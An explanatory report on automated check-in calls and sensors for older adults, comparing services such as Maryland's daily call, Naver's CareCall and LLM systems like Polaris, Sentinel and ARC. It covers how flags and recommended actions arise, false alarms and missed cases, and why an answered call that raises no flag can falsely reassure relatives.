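# Automated check-ins for older adults: how care recommendations are made, how far to rely on them, and who answers for them

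## What automated check-ins are and who is involved

An automated check-in is a scheduled contact, started or prompted by a machine, to find out how a person is. For older adults it is usually a telephone call. A computer dials at an agreed hour, and a recorded or synthetic voice asks whether the person is all right. Other services use text messages, smart speakers or sensors in the home. Automated check-ins mainly serve people who live alone, whose falls or slow decline might go unnoticed. Police in Belton, Texas, began their daily calls in 2013 after officers found a woman who had lain dead on her floor for at least two months, according to Bergal (2017), a reporter for the news service Stateline.

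The main argument for automating check-ins is that it saves labour. ICT Health's *When no one calls, AI does* (2026) calculates that a daily five-minute call to each of the Netherlands' 3.76 million residents aged 65 or over would take about 313,000 hours a day, or roughly 63,000 full-time workers each talking for five hours. This somewhat overstates the advantage of automation, since few services try to reach everyone over 65, but it explains the appeal. A computer can hold many conversations at once and pass on only those that need a person. The service's usefulness then depends on whether the computer passes on the right ones and whether someone is available to take them.

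### Four kinds of check-in

Check-ins differ in how much information they collect. The simplest record only whether the person responded. The Maryland Department of Aging runs a free daily call of this kind, and hundreds of American police departments run similar calls, in which the person presses a certain number if they are OK. Seoul's Geumcheon district instead sends a message over the messaging app KakaoTalk to socially isolated households, and staff follow up with those that have not opened it. 정 (2026), in *기술 활용 공공 혁신 373건 분석⋯카카오, 현장 성과 담은 보고서 발간*, puts the response rate at about 98%.

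A fixed-question check-in asks everyone the same short questions. CareCall, a South Korean service from the internet company Naver, started this way during the COVID-19 pandemic, asking only whether the person had a fever. Fixed questions make answers easy to compare from day to day, but they miss anything that isn't on the list.

In an open conversation, the person answers in their own words and a large language model (LLM), an AI model that generates text or speech, replies to what they said. CareCall has worked like this since November 2021. Asia Economy's *Gangnam-gu Partners with Naver Cloud to Launch Conversational AI Check-in Service* contrasts it with older services that ask short-answer questions. The conversation is still constrained, though. *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes calls that average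 about a minute and a half, have a limited number of turns, and cover meals, sleep, health, exercise and outings. Software then sorts the response to each question into "Yes" or "No", as in a questionnaire.

Home readings need no conversation. In remote patient monitoring, devices collect measurements such as weight, blood pressure and blood oxygen for someone elsewhere to review. Other schemes track behaviour. Busan Metropolitan City (2026) uses sensors to follow sleep and daily activity around the clock in a programme that it is expanding to 750 single-person households, and welfare professionals also phone each household once a week. *충주시, 9월부터 AI로 24시간 어르신 돌봄 서비스* (소, 2026) reports that in the Korean city of Chungju, a long period without smartphone use triggers a contact check, which starts with a message and can lead to a phone call or an emergency dispatch.

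An emergency pendant is easy to confuse with a check-in, but it works only when the person calls for help, so it is of little use to someone who is unconscious or too confused to press it. With check-ins, trouble that starts after one contact can go unnoticed until the next. One man whose rescue Belton's police count as a success fell after his Friday call and lay on the floor until the Monday one. The Korean island of Jeju offers both forms of protection. Smart City Korea (2024) describes a speaker that recognises cries such as "Help me" and connects to the 119 emergency number, as well as twice-weekly AI calls that dedicated staff monitor.

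A companion chatbot, by contrast, is meant to provide company, with no duty to report to anyone. The Korean firm Hyodol makes a talking doll that converses using ChatGPT and scripts, and Inquirer reports the firm's figure of around 14,500 in use. The line between companions and check-ins is not always clear. Korean authorities also hand out care devices, some of which are meant to detect signs of a lonely death, and Finland's Aapo service regularly phones older people to chat about memories and interests. The useful test is whether someone has committed to receiving what the machine finds out and acting on it.

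### From contact to action

Every kind of check-in leads to help through the same steps. The system contacts the older adult, and if there is no answer, the contact counts as a missed check-in. If there is an answer, software or a human interprets it. If it seems worrying, the system raises a flag to signal that the check-in needs human attention. The flag may come with a recommended next step, such as a call back, a visit, a clinical review or advice to the older adult. A responder, the person or service responsible for dealing with the flag, then takes action. The responder may also escalate the case, which means passing it within a set time to someone with more skill or authority.

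The Star's *‘They said AI saved me’* (2026) describes a case in which every step worked. In late 2024 Chung Yun-hee, who lives on the outskirts of Seoul, was vomiting and in severe pain when CareCall phoned her. She managed a few words and hung up. The system alerted a social worker, and within hours Chung was in surgery for an acute hernia. The case illustrates the process, but a single success is little evidence of how often it works.

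Set side by side, CareCall and Maryland's service differ at almost every link.

| Link | CareCall | Maryland's daily call |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Naver's software phones people whom a public institution's staff have registered | The state's system phones in an hour that the person chose |
| Answer | Free speech | Picking up the phone |
| Interpretation | The software analyses the replies and writes a report | Answered or unanswered |
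| Flag | A red alert on a social worker's screen, or a notice of a missed call | Repeated unanswered calls |
| Recommended next step | Review the transcript and ring the person | Check on the person |
| Responder | A social worker | A relative or neighbour, then the local non-emergency service |
| Action | A call back and, if necessary, intervention with local officials | Usually a visit |

In both cases the software does only the first part of the work. When one older person mentioned discomfort from a fractured rib, CareCall's software showed only the alert "pain around the chest". Staff who see an alert routinely read the transcript, listen to the audio and call the person back. They also correct the software's interpretation. Chung Hae-jin, who supervises the service in Gyeonggi province, told the reporters that "I'm so weak I'm ready to die" is often a figure of speech, and that staff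 often find the speaker cheerful when they call back.

A check-in service can also automate part of the interpretation while a person makes the call. At the insurer NH Nonghyup Life, nurses call and ask about meals, sleep and medication, and an AI system analyses the older person's language for changes in cognitive health. *NH농협생명 '안심돌봄 콜' 운영* (이, 2026) reports a pilot in 2026 and a full service from early 2027.

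Automated check-ins also involve organisations that the older person may never deal with. Vendors write the software, and a telephone company may carry the calls. Sejong Telecom took on that job for CareCall, along with sales, operation and technical support, according to Asia Economy's *Sejong Telecom Signs Business Agreement with Naver Cloud for Clova Care Call*. Even a small scheme can involve several organisations. Asia Economy's *Hongcheon County Introduces 'AI Care Call'* names the county, a senior welfare centre, two companies and a health ministry that sponsors the pilot.

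The buyer is seldom the person receiving the calls. American police departments buy the software and offer the calls free. In 2017 the most widely used system, RUOK, cost about $1,000 to buy and set up, and a rival cost nearly $11,000 including the first year's maintenance. In Korea the buyer is usually a local government, which can also use the calls for other work. Naver's *네이버 케어콜 사회적가치 측정* (2026), a study by researchers at Yonsei University, lists disaster guidance, damage checks and policy notices among CareCall's uses.

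Companies are starting to sell automated check-ins to private buyers. *AI가 부모님 말벗 된다...청연케어 안부콜 출시* (백, 2026) describes a daily AI call aimed at people in their fifties and sixties with ageing parents. *네이버, 의료 AI 이어 시니어 케어까지···헬스케어 사업판 키운다* (유, 2026) reports that Naver has given CareCall its own terms of service and is extending it from local government into private healthcare. The type of buyer matters because a local government can have its own welfare staff follow up when CareCall flags a problem, while a family that buys a daily call may find that it has to follow up itself.

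### History and scale

People made regular check-in calls to older adults before the calls were automated. The Tele-Help/Tele-Check programme began in Italy's Veneto region in 1988. Sakashita and Oyama (2022), in *Suicide Prevention Interventions and Their Linkages in Multilayered Approaches for Older Adults*, explain that family doctors or social workers typically referred people to the programme and that the regional government authorised each place. Users received an alarm device (Tele-Help) and short, informal calls twice a week from trained, paid staff (Tele-Check). Over 11 years, the programme served 18,600 people aged 65 or over, with a mean age of 80. Tele-Check was a precursor to automated check-ins, but because people made the calls, its results may not apply to automated systems.

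Automated calls appeared in the United States at about the same time, nearly three decades before 2017 according to Bergal. By 2017 hundreds of police agencies used them, mostly in small towns, suburbs and rural areas. Programmes were often tiny. Lighthouse Point, Florida, had nine participants and Biloxi, Mississippi, a city of about 44,000, had 14, while Belton had 130. Big cities tended not to use the calls, because officers have to visit people who do not pick up. Some towns dropped them when participants died or moved away and too few others signed up. Maryland, which describes itself as the first state with a free statewide automated service, opened the calls to any resident aged 65 or over with a telephone. The service was already running when the COVID-19 pandemic began.

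CareCall introduced the LLM and operated at a larger scale. Naver built the first version in March 2020 to monitor COVID-19 symptoms, and introduced the conversational version in Haeundae, a district of Busan, in November 2021. The official launch followed in May 2022, according to Kang's *Naver Officially Launches 'Clova Care Call'*. That August, Naver added a memory of earlier calls. By August 2024 the service operated in 128 of South Korea's 229 cities, counties and districts and had 30,000 users, twice as many as a year before, according to Asia Economy's *Naver's 'AI Check-in Calls' for Elderly Living Alone Adopted by Over Half*.

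Kang and colleagues report 140 institutions and approximately 30,000 users for March 2025. By those figures, the number of users had stopped growing, although rounding could hide a change of a few thousand either way. The newest figure, "tens of thousands" in The Star's report of May 2026, is less precise. CareCall has also expanded to Japan, where the city of Izumo adopted it in June 2025, according to Asia Economy's *Naver Cloud Showcases 'Naver Care Call' at Japan's Largest Public Sector Exhibition* (2026).

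A Korean government scheme that relies on equipment and a dedicated app is bigger still. In November 2026 KT Telecop began running the health ministry's AI-based emergency safety service for about 100,000 households of older people living alone and disabled people, under a contract worth 76.9 billion won, according to 이데일리's *KT텔레캅, 769억 규모 사업 수주..독거노인·장애인 10만 가구 돌본다* (2026). In Europe the numbers are smaller. Madrid's PALOMA pilot, which phoned people over 75 living alone, made more than 5,000 calls and completed more than 2,000 conversations, and 646 people asked municipal services to follow up, according to ICT Health. Nearly one in three completed conversations may therefore have produced a request that a human had to deal with.

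### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

A check-in system can flag someone who is fine or miss someone who has a problem. Three measures describe how often these errors happen. Sensitivity is the share of people with a problem whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without a problem whom it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have a problem.

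Suppose a service checks on 1,000 people in a day, and 20 of them have a problem that needs attention. The system flags 16 of the 20, so its sensitivity is 80%. Of the other 980, it correctly leaves 882 unflagged and flags 98, so its specificity is 90%. Staff then have 114 flags to check, of which 16 are correct, so the positive predictive value is 16 ÷ 114, or about 14%. Roughly six of every seven follow-up calls will find nothing wrong. The system also misses four people who need attention, and a relative who takes the absence of a flag to mean that all is well gets false reassurance.

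So a system can look respectable on sensitivity and specificity and still produce mostly false alarms. The reason is that healthy people far outnumber the others. With prevalence standing for the share of people who have a problem (2% here), the relation is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If the same system served a frailer group in which 200 of 1,000 people had a problem, it would raise 160 correct flags and 80 false ones, and its positive predictive value would increase to 67%.

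Larry Murphy, a police captain in Biloxi, came close to making this point when he told Bergal that "With more people, the percentage of false alarms goes up". Enrolling more people like those already in the programme raises the number of false alarms but not the percentage, which rises if the newcomers are healthier. Murphy's department did try to limit its programme to people who really needed it.

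A service can calculate its positive predictive value from its own records if staff note what they found each time they followed up a flag. Sensitivity is harder to establish because someone also has to find out what happened to the people the system did not flag. A service that rings back only the 114 will not learn about the other four unless it hears about them some other way.

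## How a check-in becomes a recommended next step

A check-in system can produce a flag, an urgency level and a recommended action, which are easily confused. The urgency level sets how soon someone should deal with the case. Maryland's daily call produces a flag and a fixed action, but it cannot rate one missed check-in as more urgent than another.

Some systems recommend an action without raising a flag. *Personalized Digital Care Program Allocation for Older Adults* (2026) simulates software that learns from earlier results which care programme to assign to each user of a Korean AI call service. The software bases its choice on traits such as age, chronic illness and living alone. Those traits stay the same in a week when the person falls ill, so the recommendation would stay the same too.

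The distinction also matters when judging the evidence, because a system may be good at one output and untested on another. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) describes Sentinel, software that the American company AnsibleHealth built to sort patients' home readings. Sentinel gives each reading an urgency level and, separately, a type of action. The researchers compared the urgency levels with clinicians' ratings and found that Sentinel picked out 88.5% of the readings that most clinicians wanted acted on within a day. They did not test whether the actions were appropriate.

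An invented case shows where information gets lost. A woman of 82 with heart failure lives alone. Heart failure can make the body retain fluid, which causes weight gain, often with tiredness and breathlessness. Her weight has been steady at 66.0 kg, but it rises by 0.4 kg a day from one Monday to the next, reaching 68.8 kg. When a check-in asks how she is, she says she is "fine, just tired". A nurse who knew about the diagnosis, the weight and the tiredness would probably want to ring her that day, but few systems bring all three together.

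### When nobody answers

The simplest rules depend only on whether the person responded. They differ in how long the system waits and whom it contacts next.

In Maryland, the computer tries twice more if the first call goes unanswered. It then phones the person's alternate, usually a relative or neighbour, and contacts the local non-emergency service only if the alternate doesn't answer either. The Maryland Department of Aging warns that, unlike some commercial alert systems, the service will not call 911. The service also makes no calls on six public holidays, so someone who answers on the day before Thanksgiving will not get another call until the day after it.

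*Using a Proactive Telecare System to Support Independence, Health, and Well-Being* (Fothergill, Latham and colleagues, 2025) describes an English service, OKEachDay, in which the older person checks in by pressing an OK button. The device plays a reminder 15 minutes before the agreed time. If the person misses even one cut-off, call-centre staff ring them, and if that fails, staff ring a contact whom the person nominated. If staff can't reach the contact either, they call the emergency services, but only if they believe the person is at critical risk.

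A programme in Pyeongchang, a rural county in South Korea, waits much longer. *Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community* (Jang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a smart speaker that asks daily questions and records whether the participant responded. By default, the system raises a flag only after three days without a response, and staff at the local health centre review flags on working days. If someone answered on Wednesday and collapsed that night, they would miss Thursday, Friday and Saturday, and staff would see the flag on Monday.

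Waiting three days plausibly avoids many false alarms. Participants typically used the speaker on about 87% of days. If that roughly reflects how often they answered, a one-day rule would flag about 13 of every 100 participants each day, most of them presumably well. A three-day rule would flag about one in 450 if missed days were independent (0.13 × 0.13 × 0.13 ≈ 0.0022). They probably aren't, since someone who goes away misses several days in a row, but the reduction would still be large. Participants can also change the period, so someone at high risk can have a shorter wait.

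None of these rules would pick up the woman with heart failure, because she responds every time. In Maryland she would answer the phone, in Pyeongchang the speaker would record a response, and with OKEachDay she would press the button, which the service takes to mean that she needs no further support. She could press another button on the OKEachDay device to speak to the call centre, but she would first have to decide that being tired was worth a call.

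The Pyeongchang programme also makes five automated phone calls over six months that do use the content of the answers. Software classifies the person's general health as positive or negative, scores their frailty and identifies new difficulties with everyday tasks. Staff review the results monthly and advise people who seem to be deteriorating to visit a clinic. A reply of "Fine, just tired" could easily count as positive, and even if it counted as negative, the next review might be weeks away.

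### When a language model makes the call

An LLM can take in much more than a button press, but staff still need the conversation turned into something they can act on. Typically, software transcribes the speech and an LLM replies. The same model or another one then summarises the call, looks for anything worrying and reports it to staff, though details can be lost at every stage of the process.

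In *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) describe Polaris 4, an elaborate system that their company, Hippocratic AI, uses for phone calls with patients. One LLM conducts the conversation. More than 30 others supervise it, each with a narrow task such as checking medicines, interpreting vital signs or judging whether a human should take over. The system can transfer the call, send a text message or book an appointment, and it checks the scheduling software to confirm that the booking exists. The model that fills in forms during the call has only part of the transcript, so another model checks them against the full conversation.

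The company divides the work this way because a single LLM can drift or omit things as a conversation gets longer. In the company's evaluation, the main model alone had a 7.4% error rate on escalation to a human, compared with 0.07% for the full system.

Short answers are particularly hard for speech recognition, which can transcribe "fine" as "five" or "no" as "now". When a transcribed reply is a single word, Polaris generates similar-sounding alternatives, and a separate model picks the one that best fits the conversation. This reduced errors on single words from 2.4% to 0.2%.

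That check wouldn't help the woman with heart failure, since the system would probably transcribe "fine, just tired" correctly. The danger comes later, when software has to fit her answer into a form. If the form asks whether she is feeling well, "yes" is a defensible reading, but it leaves out the tiredness. CareCall, which sorts replies into "Yes" or "No", carries the same risk. A free-text summary can include the tiredness, but the model writing it could still omit it as unimportant.

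It also matters whether the system connects one call with the next, since a week of tiredness is more worrying than a day of it. Sanz Ausin, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management*, explain how Hippocratic AI's agent does this. It stores "memories", which are short, self-contained pieces of information about a patient, such as a symptom, a concern about a medicine or a hobby. After each call, an LLM compares the transcript with the stored memories and works through four steps:

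1. **Update:** rewrite any memory that the call has changed, combining the old and new information.
2. **Delete:** remove memories that are out of date or that the patient has contradicted.
3. **Add:** write new memories for information that the list lacks.
4. **Filter:** discard new or rewritten memories that contain sensitive material, such as political views or passwords.

On the next call, the conversational model receives the whole list and chooses what to mention. For example, if a patient has asked about tracking their weight, the agent could later recommend that they weigh themselves daily to watch for fluid retention.

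This process is designed to keep the list current, so it preserves sequences of events poorly. Suppose the system stores "feels tired" on Monday. On Wednesday the woman says only that she is fine, and the delete step removes the memory as contradicted. On Friday she mentions being tired again, which the system adds as a new memory. When the model calls on Saturday, the list doesn't show that the tiredness began on Monday. The database keeps versions of memories, so staff might be able to reconstruct what happened if they had a reason to look.

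Sanz Ausin and colleagues analysed 4,415 calls with 4,189 patients, whose average age was 72. Patients stayed on the line to the end in 49% of the calls, and the agent used memories in 5.7%. The low figure for memories is unsurprising because patients averaged only 1.05 calls each during the study.

Calls were 2.47 minutes longer for each additional memory used, or 0.54 minutes longer among completed calls. Longer calls also give more opportunities to use memories, so this doesn't show that memories made patients talk for longer. The study found no association between memory use and patient satisfaction, and it did not examine whether memories led to better recommendations. It therefore provides little evidence about a service that calls the same person every day.

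The completion rate may matter more for check-ins. If the agent asks about breathlessness and swollen ankles near the end of the call, a tired woman may hang up before hearing those questions. A rule that checks only for unanswered calls will then count her as having responded. A service needs a separate rule for calls that end early, especially when the person has already mentioned a symptom.

Even a completed conversation can leave out important parts. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ARC, a voice assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 80 older adults over three days. ARC conducted one check-in about mood and another about memory and thinking. It also led activities covering memory skills, physical wellness, social wellness and reminiscence. Participants completed 473 sessions, which lasted six minutes on average.

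Each kind of session had a list of required parts, some of which came from established clinical methods. The researchers used another LLM to check 449 sessions for missing parts and for "drift", meaning turns in which ARC departed from the protocol. ARC's main fault was leaving out required parts, especially in the social and physical wellness sessions, which were supposed to help people set a goal and plan how to reach it. It delivered over 90% of the required clinical components in the check-ins, but only 59% in the social wellness sessions and 54% in the physical wellness sessions.

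By comparison, about 10% of ARC's turns counted as drift. This figure is less reliable, and the true rate could be considerably higher, because the LLM identified only 15 of the 30 turns that human reviewers considered drift when they checked 12 sessions. Drift was concentrated in the physical wellness sessions, where it affected about a quarter of turns.

Participants rated ARC about four out of five for tailoring conversations to their health, but they might not have noticed when tailoring was missing. Measured by similarity in meaning, ARC's replies were only slightly closer to a participant's own background information than to other participants'. The participants were also an easier group than many check-in services deal with, because their average age was 70, they took part online, and 89% had used ChatGPT before.

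If the woman with heart failure told ARC's mood check-in that she was tired, it could ask how long this had lasted and how it affected her day. Its instructions limit follow-up questions to topics like these, so it would be unlikely to ask about her ankles or her weight. Afterwards, a separate model would write a summary containing an overview, health goals, action items, distress ratings and a safety assessment. Later check-ins receive only the overview and the goals. If the summary mentioned her tiredness only under distress, the next check-in would start with no record of it.

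### When software reads the scales and the health record

On a phone call, someone has to ask for the woman's weight, but connected scales can send it automatically. The simplest way to use the readings is to flag anyone who gains more than a set amount over a given period. Kim and colleagues compiled a set of such rules to compare with Sentinel. The table shows when some of them would first flag the woman, and what would happen if she gained the same 2.8 kg over four weeks instead of one.

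| Rule | 0.4 kg a day for one week | 0.1 kg a day for four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure: over 0.9 kg in a day | Never | Never |
| Heart failure: at least 2 kg in 3 days | Never | Never |
| Heart failure: at least 2 kg in 5 days | Saturday | Never |
| Heart failure: over 2.27 kg in a week | Sunday | Never |
| Any patient: over 0.91 kg in a week | Thursday | Never |
| Any patient: over 2 kg above the 30-day median | Sunday | Never |

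The rule that flags her on Thursday is also the one most likely to flag people whose weight is only fluctuating. The full set of rules, which includes similar ones for blood pressure and blood oxygen, marked 56% of the 500 readings in the study as urgent. Looser limits would mean fewer flags but would also delay hers.

Kim and colleagues also tried an alternative that compares each reading with the person's own recent average. It calculates the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the previous 30 days' readings, then marks a reading for monitoring if it is more than two standard deviations from the mean, as urgent at three and as an emergency at four. This would probably catch the woman's rapid weight gain, because most of the 30 days would still reflect her old weight.

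A slow gain is harder to catch because it gradually becomes part of the average. Suppose that her weight has risen by the same amount, *b*, every day for a month. The latest reading is then 15.5*b* above the mean of the previous 30, and their standard deviation is about 8.7*b*:

Distance from the mean = 15.5*b* ÷ 8.7*b* ≈ 1.8 standard deviations

The daily gain cancels out, so a steady rise of any size ends up below the limit of two. The system might flag the woman in the second week and then stop flagging her even as she kept gaining weight. It also checks for sudden changes between readings, but a gain of 0.1 kg a day would usually be too small to stand out from normal variation.

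Sentinel tries to interpret each reading using the patient's health record. It runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an LLM, with 21 tools, most of which retrieve patient data. For every reading in the main test, it looked up the patient's demographics, diagnoses, medicines, previous readings and encounters with health services. It then chose what else to consult, searching clinical notes for 62% of readings and opening the details of earlier phone calls for 50%. On average, it made about 14 tool calls for a reading it rated an emergency and about nine for one it rated harmless.

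Sentinel then assigns one of four urgency levels, each with its own deadline:

- **Emergency:** contact the patient within 60 minutes.
- **Urgent:** contact the patient within 24 hours.
- **Monitor:** review the case within 14 days.
- **Not an issue:** do nothing.

It also selects one of six types of action: no action, resolving an equipment problem, teaching the patient something, coordinating their care, routine clinician review, or urgent clinician review. Keeping the action separate from the deadline is useful because a faulty blood pressure cuff and a patient who has misunderstood her medicines may need attention equally soon, but from different people.

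The instructions also require some evidence of acute instability before Sentinel raises the urgency level. A lack of recent contact, a chronic disease that has long been uncontrolled, or a large number of illnesses is not enough. Without a restriction like this, Sentinel might escalate most of its patients, who had a median of 19 recorded conditions.

One real patient in the study closely resembled the woman in the example. She was 87, had swelling in her limbs, took diuretics (medicines that remove excess fluid) and had left hospital the day before. Her weight had risen by more than 5 kg in about two days. Most of the clinicians who assessed the reading rated it "not an issue". Sentinel rated it urgent, citing her recent discharge, a blood oxygen level of 90% and other details from her record. Two doctors later reviewed the case. One agreed with Sentinel and the other considered it an emergency,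 but they could see Sentinel's reasoning, which may have influenced them.

Sentinel would probably detect the 82-year-old's weight gain, since her diagnosis and earlier weights would be in the record, but her tiredness might not be recorded there. Sentinel could find it only if the check-in service added its calls to the same record and Sentinel then opened the right one. A health provider might arrange this for its own calls, but a police department or local council that runs a daily call usually has no access to medical records. Sentinel also needs a weight reading, so if the woman felt too tired to weigh herself, it would have nothing to assess. The service would therefore need a no-answer rule for missed weigh-ins as well as missed calls.

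### Emergency triggers that bypass the model

Some systems have a fixed trigger for emergencies so that help doesn't depend on how a model interprets the conversation. In Pyeongchang, saying "Help me" to the smart speaker connects the participant to a 24-hour control centre, where staff assess the situation and send the emergency services if necessary. The trigger still relies on speech recognition, however. Jang and colleagues recorded three activations in six months, all false alarms caused by the speaker misinterpreting what someone said.

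The same approach can work with written messages. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Healink, a Chinese system that answers patients' questions after medical treatment. An emergency module intercepts messages about life-threatening problems before the rest of the system looks up the patient's history and drafts a reply. Most of the cases that doctors assessed in a blind comparison involved children, so Healink is useful here only as an example of the design.

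A safety instruction in an LLM's prompt offers weaker protection because it works only if the model follows it. ARC had a separate filter that blocked high-risk content, but it relied on instructions to the model for much of how it handled topics such as self-harm and medical advice. ARC left many required parts out of its sessions, so a service should not assume that a model will always follow such instructions. Blocking a dangerous message is also not enough in a check-in service, because someone needs to know that the person sent it.

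The woman's answer would not set off any of these triggers. Adding "tired" to the emergency phrases would be impractical because a control centre would receive far too many calls. A weight trigger would be more useful. Under the rule of at least 2 kg in five days, the scales could alert a nurse on Saturday whatever she had said on the phone, and the nurse could then ask about her breathing and her ankles. This would work only if someone was on duty to receive the alert. In Pyeongchang, where staff review flags on working days, the alert would wait until Monday.

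## What an answered call does and does not show

The woman with heart failure answers her Saturday call and says once more that she is "fine, just tired". Suppose the service then sends her daughter a message that the check-in raised no concerns, and the daughter concludes that her mother is well. That is false reassurance: the belief that a person is well because the system raised no flag. The daughter's reasoning has four steps:

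1. She answered the call.
2. She said she was fine.
3. The system flagged nothing.
4. So she is well.

People who reason like this are usually right, which makes the habit hard to break. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, of whom 20 had a problem, the system did not flag 886, and only four of those had a problem. An unflagged person therefore had about a 0.5% chance of having a problem, compared with 2% for the whole group. In the frailer group, where 200 of 1,000 had a problem, 40 of the 760 unflagged people had one, or 5.3%. An unflagged person in that group was more likely to have a problem than the average person in the first group was before the calls.

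Both figures assume that the system catches 80% of problems in everyone. It probably catches a smaller share in people who say very little, and there are many such people.

### She answered

If the older adult answered the call themselves, they are alive, conscious and able to reach the phone. That is nearly all a service needs to know if its purpose is to stop people from lying undiscovered for weeks. An answered call is much weaker evidence about someone's mood, because unhappy people also answer the phone.

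Choi, Khor and colleagues, in *Who is left behind?* (2026), studied 2,990 people in Jeongeup, a rural part of South Korea, who had agreed to receive weekly calls from CareCall. Their average age was 78, and 36% lived alone. Each received 12 or 13 calls over three months and completed a face-to-face survey. After the researchers allowed for other differences, people with more depressive symptoms answered more of their calls, as did older people and those living alone. How often participants were in touch with family and friends made no detectable difference. The participants with more depressive symptoms may have been at home more, or glad of the company. Whatever the reason, answering every call is not a sign that someone is in good spirits.

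Some people also answer every call but say almost nothing. Khor and Choi, in *Typologies of older adult engagement with AI check-in calls* (2026), analysed transcripts and recordings from 2,727 CareCall users in Jeongeup, many of whom were probably also in the other study. Software extracted 17 measures from the calls, including how many the person completed, how varied their vocabulary was and how much of the time was silence. The researchers then grouped users with similar patterns using a statistical method called latent class analysis, and found six types.

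| Type | Share of users | How they took part |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 24% | Answered reliably but spoke little |
| Task-oriented | 23% | Brief and efficient |
| Expressive | 16% | Highly engaged, with rich speech |
| Positive | 15% | Steady participation in a positive tone |
| Inconsistent | 12% | Limited, hesitant speech |
| Disengaged | 9% | Rarely responded |

A service that records only whether people pick up would give the silent users, about 650 people, an excellent record. But "silent" describes only how they spoke, so a silent user could be content, bored, hard of hearing or depressed.

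In the two Jeongeup studies, Choi and colleagues found that smartphone owners answered fewer calls, while Khor and Choi found that more engaged users were more likely to own a smartphone. Both can be true, because answering often and talking at length are different habits. Smartphone owners may be out more or screen their calls, and still have more to say when they answer. A service that measures engagement by the number of answered calls would rank them below users who answer often but say little, even though it learns more from the smartphone owners.

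### She said she was fine

The second step depends on what the system allowed the woman to say. *Patient Perspectives on Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Atrial Fibrillation Self-Management* reports interviews with people who received automated calls about a heart rhythm disorder. They found the calls easy to respond to but could not elaborate on the preset answers. Some questions did not apply to them, and without a "does not apply" option they sometimes had to pick a wrong answer. A clinician reading the record later could not tell those answers from the others.

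Open conversation removes that constraint, but many people still give very short answers. *AI health calls fail when conversations stay rigid* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in the Journal of Medical Internet Research of calls that two public check-in services in Seoul made during 2024. One service used an LLM and the other followed a script. The researchers measured replies in *eojeol*, the units between spaces in written Korean, which are roughly equivalent to words. They divided recipients into a talkative group and a terse one.

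The talkative group averaged 1.36 words per turn and the terse group 0.50. A gap was expected because the researchers used the length of replies to form the groups. Any spoken reply contains at least one word, so an average of 0.50 suggests that at least half of the terse group's turns contained no countable word. Those turns may have been silent, or they may have been mumbled replies that the speech recognition missed.

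Even after the researchers adjusted for text length, the talkative group used words expressing pain, anxiety and resignation 2.7 to 3.4 times as often as the other group. They also said 2.7 times as much per turn, so a typical turn would have contained roughly seven to nine times as many such words. Expressions of thanks were about equally common in both groups, with a ratio of 1.05. Talkative recipients often thanked the caller and described severe loneliness or chronic pain in the same call, so politeness is a poor guide to how someone is.

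Yesil concludes that scripted calls suppress signs of distress and give care managers a false sense of security. That would follow if the terse recipients felt as bad as the talkative ones but didn't say so. But they may have been better off, since people in pain have more to tell a caller who asks about their health. The method of counting could also have produced part of the difference, because someone who replies "yes" when asked whether anything hurts has reported pain without using a word for it. Adjusting for length does not correct this, because very short replies are mostly words like "yes" and "no".

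To choose between these explanations, researchers would need a measure of distress that does not depend on how much people say on the phone, such as a home interview with members of both groups. The Seoul researchers allowed for each recipient's earlier rating for risk of a solitary death, but such a rating cannot show how someone felt on the day of a call. The word counts show at most that talkative recipients disclose more. A service that records terse recipients as being well is guessing, because their condition is unknown.

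The evidence that an LLM gets people to talk more is also only suggestive. Recipients of the LLM calls were more likely to be in the talkative group, but so were women and older people. The researchers accounted for age, gender and the risk rating, but recipients were not randomly assigned to the two services, so the people on each may have differed in other ways. Replies grew longer over repeated calls in the talkative group but not in the terse group, so a service may be wrong to expect reticent people to open up once they are used to the calls.

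### The system flagged nothing

A short reply gives the software little to interpret, and the software may treat the lack of evidence as a good sign. *Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) shows this happening when software assesses frustration. Most of the researchers work for Ufonia, a London company, and they used recordings of a voice agent that phones eye patients for routine follow-up. In more than 2,000 calls, about 59% of the patients' turns were one or two words long.

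The researchers tested whether a model could recognise a frustrated patient from the transcript alone. Three people listened to each turn in six calls and labelled it frustrated or not, and the researchers selected 75 turns of each kind. They then added 24 calls in which one person labelled every turn. Five AI models judged each turn twice, once from the transcript and once from the audio.

The listeners considered 39 one-word turns in the 30 calls frustrated. Working from the transcripts, each of the five models caught three or four of them, and all five caught the same three. They missed the others because a frustrated turn can look the same in a transcript as one that isn't frustrated. In one call, a patient said "No." when the agent asked about pain, and the listeners heard no frustration. Eighteen turns later, the patient said "No." again as the agent began to recite a summary, and this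 time the listeners did hear frustration.

The listeners could play the surrounding turns, but that advantage explains little of the models' failure. The models had judged each turn in isolation. When the researchers repeated the test on the six original calls and included what the agent had just said, the three models they tried went from detecting two of 21 frustrated one-word turns to detecting between three and five.

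The important figure for false reassurance is the share of cleared turns that were actually frustrated. The researchers counted a turn as confidently cleared if two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both labelled it not frustrated on every run. Of the turns cleared on the transcript, 13.0% were frustrated, compared with 6.9% of those cleared on the audio. Nearly half of the turns wrongly cleared on the transcript were one word long.

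Those percentages are higher than a service should expect in ordinary use. The researchers looked for calls with low satisfaction ratings or complaints about speaking to a machine, and they made half of the turns from the first six calls frustrated ones. The comparison between transcript and audio is sounder, because the models judged the same turns both ways. The 24 added calls are also more informative about rates, since the researchers kept the natural mix of turns within them:

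| 24 added calls, 564 turns | Transcript | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Turns frustrated before any clearing | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Turns confidently cleared | 491 | 288 |
| Cleared turns that were frustrated | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Turns left for someone to check | 73 | 276 |

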